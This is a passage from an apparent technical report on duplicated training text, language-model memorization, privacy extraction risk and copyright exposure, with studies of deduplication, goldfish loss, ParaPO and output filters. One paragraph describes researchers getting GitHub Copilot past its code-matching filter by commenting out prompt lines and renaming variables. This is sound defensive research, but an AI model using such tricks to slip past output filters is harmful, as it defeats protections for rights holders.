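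The FineWeb test also couldn't show much of the harm from those copies, because it used a random sample of 350 billion tokens from 20 trillion. A sample that size contains, on average, fewer than two of a page's 96 copies, while a developer who trains on the full corpus gets all of them.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this difference directly. They reduced a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result:

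| How the team chose the text | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 |
| Remove near-duplicates everywhere, then sample | 41.7 |
| Sample documents at random | 44.4 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates | 45.8 |

The first sample had about as much repetition as the full corpus and produced by far the worst model, while the last had almost none and produced the best. The number of copies is therefore a useful sign of a document's quality, but a developer can use it without training on the extra copies. The best result in this comparison, 46.1, came from ranking documents by both their copy count and a quality classifier, then keeping one copy of each.

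Builders also choose whether to deduplicate across sources. They often deduplicate each source separately, so a licence that appears in both the web pages and the code stays in both. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a search across all of SlimPajama's sources and reports that Common Crawl and GitHub had the most duplication. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* also covers the whole mixture. When two documents match, it keeps the one from the higher-ranked source. Its builders accept some false matches so that the pipeline runs faster and finds more duplicates.

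### Copies that survive a divided search

Most builders, like the Olmo team, split a large corpus into parts and search each part separately for repeated passages, so they never compare copies in different parts. How many copies remain depends on what the software does when it finds two or more in the same part.

Suppose a passage has $C$ copies, and each lands at random in one of $N$ parts. If the software deletes every copy that has a match in its part, only copies that are alone survive. Wang and colleagues show that the expected number is

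$$C\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}.$$

If it keeps one copy per part instead, the number is the expected count of parts with at least one copy, which is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C}\right).$$

For 57 parts, the number in the Olmo pipeline, this gives:

| Copies before | Copies left if all matches go | Copies left if one per part stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 29 |
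| 500 | 0.1 | 57 |

Deleting all matches removes every copy of a licence notice that appears 500 times, but leaves half the copies of a story published on forty sites. The main text of *Olmo 3* says that at least one copy of each repeated passage stays, while its appendix describes removing them all, so either column could apply. RefinedWeb's builders divided their corpus into 100 parts and considered large groups of duplicates, such as licences, effectively removed because every part contains some of the copies. But if each part keeps one copy, as many as 100 could remain.

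### How many copies to keep

Keeping one copy is the simplest rule. The alternatives are to limit the number of copies depending on the passage, or to keep every copy and give each a smaller weight in the training loss. Forty copies weighted at 1/40 each would together count about as much as one.

Wang and colleagues set a limit. They count a passage's copies across the whole corpus, then use the first formula above with $N = 33.3$ to decide how many to keep. Since $N$ is no longer a number of parts, they can choose it freely. The limit also falls as the passage gets longer, reaching one copy at 512 characters. This gives:

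| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 200 characters long | Kept if 600 characters long |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 | 8 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning is that a short phrase with a few copies is often a quotation or a common expression, while long or very common passages are usually templates. The team compared this limit with other rules by training models on 295 billion tokens of educational web pages:

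| Deduplication | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents | 51.51 |
| Documents, then all but one copy of each repeated passage | 52.14 |
| Documents, then substring search in parts | 52.79 |
| Documents, then the limit by count and length | 52.90 |

Removing repeated passages improved benchmark scores in every case, though the differences were small, and it also helps reduce memorization. Limiting the number of copies did better than keeping only one. The team didn't test memorization, but the extra copies should be fairly safe, since no passage starts with a limit above 13 at these settings. The rule that spares short runs is the greater risk because it has no upper limit on copies.

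### Repeating documents on purpose

Some corpora remove duplicates thoroughly and then put repetition back in. The builders of *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than a thousand languages other than English, remove near-duplicates across all crawls and record how many copies each document had. They then use their quality filters to decide how often to repeat it:

1. For each number of copies, they measure what share of documents the filters reject.
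2. Documents with the copy count that has the lowest rejection rate appear ten times.
3. Documents with a copy count whose rejection rate is above average appear once.
4. The others get a number in between.

In French and most other languages checked, the filters rejected a larger share of documents with no copies or very many copies than of those with a moderate number. The most common boilerplate therefore appears once, while pages with a moderate number of copies appear most often. Many agency stories fall in that range. The ten appearances are identical, whereas the original copies differed slightly, and exact copies contribute more to memorization than altered ones.

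*Olmo 3* discards the copy counts and relies on a classifier instead. It sorts the deduplicated web pages into 24 topics, ranks the pages in each topic by quality, drops the bottom 40% and repeats higher-ranked pages more often, up to about seven times for the top 5%. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this gave better predictions on questions, mathematics and code than keeping only the best pages and repeating them all equally. *Olmo 3* treats code similarly. The final mix has 409 billion tokens of GitHub code from a pool of 137 billion, so an average file appears about three times, along with any licence notice at its top.

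Repeating pages multiplies any copies that deduplication missed. If 20 to 29 copies of an agency story survive and the classifier puts them all in the top 5%, the model could see the story 140 to 200 times. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, that is one copy per 30 to 42 billion tokens, close to the density at which Hubble's larger model showed clear signs of memorization. Few stories will appear this often, but a designer concerned with memorization would count the surviving copies of a page's passages before deciding to repeat the page.

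A developer short of text still has good reason to repeat some of it. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model can train on the same data about four times before the benefit drops noticeably. They also found that, with stronger weight decay (a setting that keeps the model's weights small), ten passes over a carefully filtered corpus beat one pass over a corpus ten times the size. They studied only performance, not whether the models recited their training text.

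### Skipping tokens during training

The goldfish loss reduces recitation even when copies remain. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave about one token in $k$ out of the training loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{n} G_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $G_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for the others, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them in that passage. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

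The method fails if it skips different tokens in different copies, because the model then learns each token from some copy. Skipping every fourth token from the start of a page has this problem, since a longer headline shifts which tokens are skipped. Hans and colleagues, who give syndicated news as their example, instead use a hash of the 13 preceding tokens to decide whether to skip a token, so the same 13 tokens always lead to the same choice about the next one.

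They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with $k = 4$. They then trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens in which 2,000 Wikipedia passages each appeared 50 times. With $k = 3$ or 4, the models' continuations were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never seen the passages.

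Results for larger models are similar. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) scores how much of a passage appears in the output in the right order, where 1 is a perfect match. After 128 exposures, its 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages with the ordinary loss and below 0.4 with the goldfish loss, which skipped only 2% of tokens. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), which skipped half of all tokens, models with 70 and 405 billion parameters reproduced about as little of the text in the experiment as of text outside it. The 405-billion-parameter model still reproduced slightly more as training went on, probably because it had already memorized some of the skipped tokens in its original training.

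The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. With $k = 4$, a developer needs about a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. Hans and colleagues found that, with that extra text, models predicted new text about as well as models trained with the ordinary loss. They also found that benchmark scores were not consistently lower. Membership inference still worked almost as well, so others can still detect that the model trained on a text even though the loss prevents the model from reciting it.

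The goldfish loss gives less protection when copies are not identical. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a large open model trained with this loss, reports that small differences between copies change which tokens are skipped. For that model, a hash of the 50 preceding tokens determined whether to skip each token. Suppose a newspaper makes five separate one-token changes to a 600-token story. The decision to skip may then differ at about 250 later positions, compared with 65 for a 13-token hash. At those positions, with $k = 4$, a token skipped in one version has a three-in-four chance of counting toward the loss in the other. Hashing fewer tokens is safer for edited news, but with too few, the model may never learn to finish common names.

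The goldfish loss should also do less for boilerplate, because the skipped tokens are easy to guess. Take a 48-token passage with $k = 4$, and suppose the model gives each learned token a probability of 0.99. If it gives each of the 12 skipped tokens 0.6, as it might in a news story, its chance of producing the passage is

$$0.99^{36} \times 0.6^{12} \approx 0.0015.$$

For a legal notice in which it can guess each skipped token with a probability of 0.95, the chance is about 0.38.

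### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

A developer whose model is already trained can teach it to avoid its memorized wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, prompted a model with the openings of a million web documents and picked the 16,000 passages it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase $y$ to the original $x$ by minimizing

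$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\right).$$

The subscripts refer to the model during and before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

For comparison, the team also tried unlearning, which lowers the probability of chosen texts, in this case books. The table gives the percentage of web and book passages the model largely reproduced, the share of 11-word sequences in its creative writing that also occur in the Pile, and the percentage of well-known public-domain texts it could quote on request:

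| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| After ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning reduced copying almost only from the books it targeted. ParaPO reduced all three kinds of copying, including from passages outside its training set, but the model lost nearly all of its ability to quote. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.0 to 61.2.

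A second version trains the model with an instruction that allows or forbids copying, and reverses the preference when copying is allowed. Chen and colleagues applied this to Tülu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and mixed in ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model could quote 27.5% of the texts, compared with 28.0% before, which shows that the memorized text is still in the weights. With copying forbidden, its web score fell from 19.9 to 7.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it answers requests, also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9.

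Ordinary chat training had already lowered the web score from 33.4 to 19.9. Telling the chat model not to copy lowered it only to 16.0. The tests included no model above 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

### Filtering the output

An output filter compares a model's output with the training data before it is shown. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a 10-token sequence from the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero and the model outputs a different one.

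Storing every 10-token sequence from the 800 GB Pile in a Bloom filter took 40.5 GB, and leaving out rare sequences reduced this to 1.6 GB. The filter therefore needs little memory, but it also blocks common phrases of ten tokens or more.

A filter that blocks exact copies of stored sequences still lets models recite memorized text. When the filter forced GPT-Neo models to change a token, they sometimes misspelled a word, added a space or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage. Without any filter, counting such close matches revealed up to twice as much memorization as counting exact ones. Cooper and colleagues have since found a similar gap in a newer model.

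The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had the same weakness in 2022. Its optional filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues asked for a famous square-root routine, and the filter stopped it. When they put a comment mark before each line of the prompt, or gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the routine. It also printed the GNU licence notice with odd capitals and a misspelling, which was enough to get past the filter. A filter that ignored case, spacing and comment marks would catch some of these outputs, but not the ones with renamed variables.

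### A plan for agency news and licensed code

Suppose a company wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of news and 100 billion tokens of code. One agency story appears on forty sites, and the crawler saved each page three times. The Apache licence notice is at the top of 200,000 code files. The company wants the model to learn facts from the news without reproducing articles verbatim, and to write the notice correctly when a programmer asks for it.

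1. **Count before deleting.** Hash every page and file, keep one of each exact duplicate, and record how many there were. The story drops from 120 copies to forty.
2. **Search all the news at once.** At the storage rate Lee and colleagues reported for C4, a suffix array for 200 billion tokens takes about 1.7 TB, so there is no need to divide the corpus. Articles count as the same story if shared runs of 50 tokens or more cover at least half of the shorter one.
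3. **Keep the agency's own version.** It has the dateline and credit that newspapers often cut. If a newspaper added its own reporting, keep that article whole but leave the agency's paragraphs out of the loss. The model then reads them as context without training on them again. This borrows from the goldfish loss, but none of the studies above tested it.
4. **Treat licence notices separately from code.** Ignore comment marks, years and names when counting them, and leave the files whole. Let the notice count towards the loss in 100 files and serve as context in the rest. Leave the names on copyright lines out of the loss everywhere.
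5. **Limit total exposures.** For news, the number of copies times the number of repeats should be at most four. In Hubble's smaller corpus, word-for-word recitation began to rise only at 16 copies. A larger model would need a lower limit.
6. **Use the goldfish loss on the news.** A 13-token hash suits agency copy, which newspapers mostly cut from the ends. With $k = 4$, it takes 50 billion tokens out of the loss, a reasonable price for protection against reprints that the search missed.

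The alternative is a typical pipeline that chooses its settings for benchmark scores. Suppose it removes duplicate files but leaves their notices, searches the news in 20 parts, keeps one copy per part, and repeats the best news four times and the code three times:

| Text | Copies in the raw data | Times trained on, typical pipeline | Times trained on, this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency story | 120 | About 70 | At most 4 |
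| Apache notice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 100 |

The figure of 100 copies for the notice is a guess. A model completed about half of the passages that had 100 copies in the Pile, so the company should test a small trial model and raise the number if that model gets the notice wrong.

Before release, the company should prompt the model with openings from several points in each of a few thousand stories, count close matches as well as exact ones, and compare the results with later stories from the same agency. If the model still reproduces the news, the company can first look for copies the search missed and retrain if it can afford to. Otherwise, the version of ParaPO with a switch is the better choice, because the plain version could also stop the model from reproducing licences. An output filter can then block long matches with the news archive, ignoring case and spacing and exempting licence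 texts.

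## What repeated text means for privacy

A language model is much more likely to reveal someone's phone number or address if that detail appears many times in the training data. Repetition of the boilerplate around the detail seems to matter less. On limited evidence, a name that appears once is hard to recover even if it sits in a template that appears on thousands of pages. Deduplication therefore mainly protects people whose details were copied along with the surrounding text.

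### How personal details get copied

Personal details often spread because they are attached to text that other people republish:

| Type of text | Personal details | What multiplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Press officer's name, phone number and email address | Every release from that officer, on every site that carries it |
| Licence header | Programmer's name and email address | Every file in the project, and every copy of the project |
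| Email signature | Name, job title and phone number | Every message, and every reply that quotes it |
| Directory page | Name, address and phone number | Other directories that copy the listing |
| Court notice | Names of the parties, sometimes an address | Every newspaper and legal site that prints it |
| Agency story | Name of a witness, victim or defendant | Every client site |

A press officer wants people to find the phone number in a press release, but a witness named in a news agency story usually had no say in whether their name was published. If one newspaper later removes the name, it remains on the other sites that ran the story and in earlier crawls of the newspaper's page.

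According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023), reports of sensitive personal information appearing in deployed systems were a major concern behind a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI.

### Detecting passages with one copy or many

Kandpal and colleagues measured how well membership inference works for passages that appear different numbers of times in the training data. They generated 100-character passages with a 345-million-parameter model and sorted those found in its training data by copy count, from 1 to 800. They then tested whether three membership inference methods could tell these passages from 25,000 generated passages that were not in the training data.

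Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same membership inference score used for Hubble. It gives the probability that a training passage ranks above a new one. All three methods scored close to chance (0.5) on passages with one copy, while the highest score on heavily duplicated passages was 0.90.

A score near 0.5 can still hide a few exposed passages. Kandpal and colleagues also set the threshold so that only 0.1% of new passages would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the best method caught up to 60% of heavily duplicated passages and 10% of those with one copy. Guessing would catch only 0.1%. If a tenth of the single-copy passages stand out clearly and the rest look like new text, the AUROC is about

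$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55,$$

which is still close to chance.

Most passages the method flagged would be false alarms, even if all the copied text were heavily duplicated. About one in 1,000 generated passages was copied, so a million passages would include about 1,000 copied ones. If all of those were heavily duplicated, the method would correctly flag 600 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 new passages. If each had only one copy in the training data, it would correctly flag 100 and still wrongly flag about 1,000.

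These figures cover only passages that the model generated without a prompt. Some of the single-copy passages may be common wording that the model would have produced anyway. The results also don't show how easily someone could detect a private record that the model never generates.

### One name in a template that fills thousands of pages

Suppose a directory site has 20,000 pages that give each business's address, phone number and opening hours in the same few sentences. One page is for Maren Oldcastle, a fictional piano teacher who works from home and whose name appears nowhere else on the web. If a model has memorized the template's fixed wording perfectly, does that make her phone number easier to extract?

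If the prompt doesn't include her name, the large number of pages protects her, because even a model that had memorized the whole site would produce her page only about once in every 20,000 directory pages it generated.

If the prompt contains her name, the template makes the model almost certain to print something that looks like a phone number, but it barely changes the chance that the number is hers. Even if the area code can be inferred from the town, a model that hasn't memorized her page has about a one in 10 million chance of guessing the remaining seven digits.

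The template could still affect how well the model memorizes those seven digits. The model already predicts the fixed wording, so her name, address and number account for nearly all the loss on her page and most of the training update. But 19,999 other pages train the model to predict different digits after the same words.

The biographies in the Hubble experiments are the closest test of this case. They all share one template, which probably appeared in around 50,000 documents, judging by the proportions that Wei and colleagues used for the inserted texts as a whole. The table compares the biographies with the book passages inserted into the same 8-billion-parameter model, using membership inference based on the loss:

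| Copies of the text | Biographies from the template | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one copy, a biography was no easier to detect than a page from a novel, and both scores were close to chance. The most sensitive of the four methods tested raised the biography score to only 0.571.

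Biographies were easier to detect at 4 and 16 copies, which may be partly due to their template. Because they share the same fixed wording, unseen biographies are probably all about equally predictable, which makes a small effect of training easier to notice. Their random codes and email addresses may also contribute, since training has more room to improve predictions of surprising text. A repeated template might therefore reduce the number of copies needed for detection, but one copy still wasn't enough. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by keeping one person's page the same and varying the number of other pages that use the template.

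### Contact details in memorized templates

At first sight, a master's thesis suggests that templates do expose contact details. Leybzon (2024), in *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, gave OLMo 7B, an open model, the first 32 tokens of about 1.2 million training documents. The model completed the next 32 tokens exactly for 2.19% of them. Contact information made up 1.59% of these memorized passages but only 0.48% of a random sample, which implies that the model completed about

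$$2.19\% \times \frac{1.59}{0.48} \approx 7\%$$

of the passages with contact information. Many of the passages that stayed memorized through most of training followed a template, especially those with contact details. The corpus still contained them even though its compilers had filtered out text that software identified as personal.

A model can complete a contact page exactly without revealing any contact details. One template in the thesis describes a named person's listing as including a phone number, a fax number and a street address, but gives none of them. The name is already in the prompt, so the model can complete the passage by repeating the name.

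The threefold excess is also uncertain. A language model sorted the passages into categories and made some clear mistakes. When Leybzon repeated the analysis with Pythia 6.9B, contact information made up 0.57% of memorized passages and 0.45% of the random sample, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

News made up 7.15% of the random sample but only 0.22% of the passages OLMo had memorized. This is some reassurance for private people named in agency stories, at least when the corpus has few duplicates. However, the test covered only the openings of documents, where copies of an agency story differ most.

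### Recovering details about a known person

Wei and colleagues also tested how easily someone could recover a missing detail from a biography, depending on what they already knew. Given all the text before the detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always recovered it once a biography had 16 copies. The same was true for the openings of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt contained only the person's name.

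Leakage also depended on the type of detail. The model could produce email addresses from every kind of prompt. It could reproduce a random identification code when given the preceding biography, but when given only the name, it wrote a generic sentence. Models that had never seen the biographies could sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name, so some correct answers were not leaks.

Rewording a text does not protect the facts in it. Wei and colleagues trained another model on different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter version supplied details from the name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. Paraphrases add little to verbatim memorization, but they seem to help a model learn facts that it can recall in other contexts. If forty newsrooms each rewrite a story about a private person, a model may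 be unable to reproduce any version but still able to state what happened to that person.

Personal details can also be recovered from a model that a company fine-tunes on its own records. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on data in which records with an email address or phone number appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before the address or number and checked whether the output contained it. LLaMA 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of these details with 5 copies, 64.4% with 10 and 94.7% with 20. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none with up to 10 copies, but 61.7% with 50.

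Different records had different copy counts in that experiment, so the team also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 records at each count:

| Copies | Details recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

This shows that the extra copies caused the increase. Training in the main experiment made three passes over the data, so five copies meant 15 exposures. Fine-tuning data is also far smaller than a web corpus, so these counts don't correspond to the number of web pages that mention someone.

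Membership inference did not reliably predict which details the model would reveal. Noor and colleagues compared the membership scores of details in the training data with whether the model revealed them. The best score had an AUROC of only 0.69, so a company that wants to know whether its model reveals phone numbers has to test for that directly.

### Deduplication as a privacy measure

Deduplication should help protect privacy because an outsider can only extract text that the model outputs, and models rarely output text that appears only once in their training data. In the C4 experiment, training without repeated passages led the model to copy about one-twentieth as much distinct text. Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication for privacy because it takes little compute and doesn't harm the model's general predictions.

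But the 400-character passages counted there are far longer than a phone number, and a press officer's contact line may fall below the method's 50-token minimum. If the line appears under 300 different announcements with different text around it, all 300 copies can remain. A developer can find such lines by searching separately for repeated email addresses and phone numbers, which have a recognizable format.

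The deduplication method also matters for directory pages. MinHash keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates and removes the rest, along with most of the personal details on them. Substring search can delete the repeated wording but leave the names and numbers, so removing whole pages is better for privacy.

Deduplication can also miss slightly altered copies of a passage, which still help a model memorize it. If ten sites each make small edits to a court notice, their versions may pass through deduplication with all the names intact.

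Models sometimes memorize rare text too. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found some complex passages that two models could nearly reproduce long after being trained on them only once, in deduplicated data. Certain passages seemed forgotten in one saved version of a model but reappeared in a later one, even though the model had not been trained on them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring such passages back. A single test of the finished model could therefore miss text that further training would reveal.

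These passages may not really have been rare. Both examples printed in the paper look like boilerplate. One is a blog's disclaimer about checking product claims with the manufacturer, and the other is an automated message that directs Spanish speakers to a different chat channel. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if it shared at least 30 tokens in a row with another training example, so the count could miss slightly different versions. They measured complexity by how much a compression program could shrink each passage on its own, which doesn't show whether the wording is common elsewhere. Repeated text also made up most of what the models had memorized.

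The evidence that models memorize unique personal details after one exposure is weak, but developers should still remove sensitive records rather than rely on their rarity.

### Differential privacy and repeated records

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. A training method $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

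$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When both parameters are small, training would be nearly as likely to produce the same model without the record. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights (clipping) and adding random noise to every update.

The guarantee covers one record, while a person's phone number may be in many. Applying the inequality $k$ times, once for each copy, gives a much weaker guarantee for all the copies together:

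$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{k\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

In their main experiment, Noor and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. With these values, the two terms grow as follows:

| Copies | Multiplier $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | About 22,000 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | About 3.3 million | 0.22 |
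| 4 | About 485 million | More than 1 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so with four copies the differential privacy inequality holds for any training method and guarantees nothing. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers who train with differential privacy still need to remove duplicates. A guarantee for each person instead of each record would cover all the copies, but the developer would have to know which records concern the same person.

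In practice, differential privacy worked much better than this calculation suggests. With it, Noor and colleagues recovered no details in 9,600 attempts, even from records with 50 copies. Sampling ten answers per detail also recovered none. Clipping without noise delayed leaks in some models, but it raised the share of details that Gemma 3 1B revealed at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The guarantee describes the worst case, so real attacks can fail even when it is too weak to be meaningful. Stronger attacks might still succeed, and the protection also made the models much less accurate. On a language test with three possible answers, the accuracy of LLaMA 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%, and that of VaultGemma 1B fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing. Part of the protection may come from the models learning less.

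The protection from differential privacy doesn't extend to later training. VaultGemma's developers used it in the model's original training, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model revealed 45.8% of the details that had 50 copies.

### When a model counts as containing personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a trained model as well as to its training data. Whether it applies to the model depends largely on whether someone can extract personal data from the model.

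The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities' application of the GDPR consistent, addressed this question at the request of the Irish authority. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must have an insignificant likelihood of two things:

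- someone directly extracting personal data about the people in the training data
- a user obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

National authorities decide case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer who tests only with greedy decoding probably hasn't tested enough.

If a developer broke the law while training a model but later makes the model anonymous and can show that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it.

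The French authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into a method for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), which lists warning signs that a model may contain personal data. These include exact and approximate duplicates, and rare data about unusual individuals. Maren Oldcastle's directory page has features of both because it places a unique name in repeated wording. The CNIL recommends removing duplicates, but does not treat the absence of warning signs as proof that a model is anonymous. In most cases, such as a large language model trained on unmodified web data, it expects developers to test whether attacks can identify people from the model.

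The CNIL accepts that using a system built around a model that isn't anonymous may sometimes fall outside the GDPR, provided that robust measures prevent extraction and that attack tests on the system support this.

If the GDPR applies, people can exercise their rights over the model itself, including the right to have their data erased. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* acknowledges that this is particularly difficult for models and calls for realistic and proportionate solutions. Current methods for removing memorized text from a model are imprecise. Wei and colleagues tried three of them on biographies with 256 copies, and each method also damaged the model's recall of similar biographies it was meant to retain. A developer who instead retrains the model has to find every page with the person's details, not only the one named in the request.

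## What repeated text means for copyright

Much of the boilerplate that models reproduce is free to copy, so reproducing it rarely infringes copyright. News agency stories are a bigger problem, because copyright protects them and dozens of sites may carry each one. A German court has held that a model contains a copy of song lyrics if it can reproduce them. US courts have not decided that question.

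### Which repeated text copyright protects

Training works the same way on protected and unprotected text. OpenAI (2026) told a New York court that nothing in pretraining, the main stage of training, lets a model distinguish idioms and public-domain texts from passages that recur because a copyrighted work is popular.

Copyright protects an author's original wording but not the facts or ideas it conveys. For the kinds of text that models often recite, this gives roughly the following picture:

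| Repeated text | Position under copyright | Risk in reciting it |
|---|---|---|
| Apache or GNU licence notice | Its publisher wants programmers to copy it | Very low |
| Scripture and old speeches | Mostly in the public domain, except for recent translations | Low |
| Sports results and other filled-in templates | The facts are free and the wording has little protection | Low |
| Terms of use and contracts | Much of the wording is standard, but some is original | Low |
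| Press release | Protected, but the issuer wants news sites to reprint it | Low |
| Agency story | Protected, and each client pays to print it | High |
| Song lyrics | Strongly protected | High |
| Open-source code | Protected, with reuse allowed on conditions | Depends on the conditions |

Counting recited passages therefore overstates the copyright risk, because they include many licences, legal notices and religious texts.

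Lawyers call the copyright protection of mostly factual writing "thin". Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that thin protection covers only literal or nearly identical copying. A chatbot is therefore fairly unlikely to infringe copyright when it retells a news agency story in new words, but it risks infringing when it repeats the story verbatim.

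Wording can also lose protection once it becomes an industry standard, as a common contract clause might. An agency story is unlikely to lose protection this way, even if forty newspapers print it under licence, because others can report the same event without using its sentences.

When a model recites a news story, the newspaper that printed it may not own the story. A client paper usually has a licence to publish an agency's text, while the agency keeps the copyright. A developer that makes a deal with the newspaper therefore gains no rights to the agency's stories, but a deal with the agency could in principle cover all forty copies. OpenAI has named AP among its early news partners.

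### Crawler blocks and copies on other sites

A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file on its site that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The request applies only to that site, not to copies of its pages elsewhere. If a news agency disallows a crawler, the crawler can still collect the agency's stories from client newspapers, from sites that copied them without permission and from public archives.

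By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If forty client sites ran a story and blocked the crawlers at that rate, about 21 copies would remain open to them. That could still be enough for a model to memorize the story, depending on the size of the model and its corpus.

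Blocks also come too late for text that a crawler has already collected. The Times adopted OpenAI's opt-out in August 2023, months after the release of GPT-4. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl captures some articles despite their paywalls, because its crawler never runs the code that checks for a subscription. In April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling unauthorized use of its members' articles.

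Developers can also filter the data after collecting it. OpenAI says it used a blocklist to remove the suing publishers' domains from its Common Crawl data, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But a domain blocklist, like a crawler block, misses copies on other sites. To remove those, a developer would have to search the whole corpus for the articles' text. Agencies could help, since they hold the original of every story.

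OpenAI and news publishers dispute the legal effect of leaving a site open. In *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI argues that publishers who knew how to block its Browse feature, and didn't, gave it an implied licence. This argument does not cover training, because Browse fetches web pages while ChatGPT answers a question. The publishers reply that copyright owners have no duty to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, their blocks and their lawsuits, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Even if OpenAI wins this point, the argument applies poorly to news agency stories, because a newspaper that leaves its site open can hardly license a story it doesn't own.

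Ignoring a website's instructions telling bots to stay away may not in itself break the law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technological measures that control access to protected works. In December 2025, the judge in the New York cases ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that such instructions count as one of these measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

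### The New York Times exhibit and OpenAI's reply

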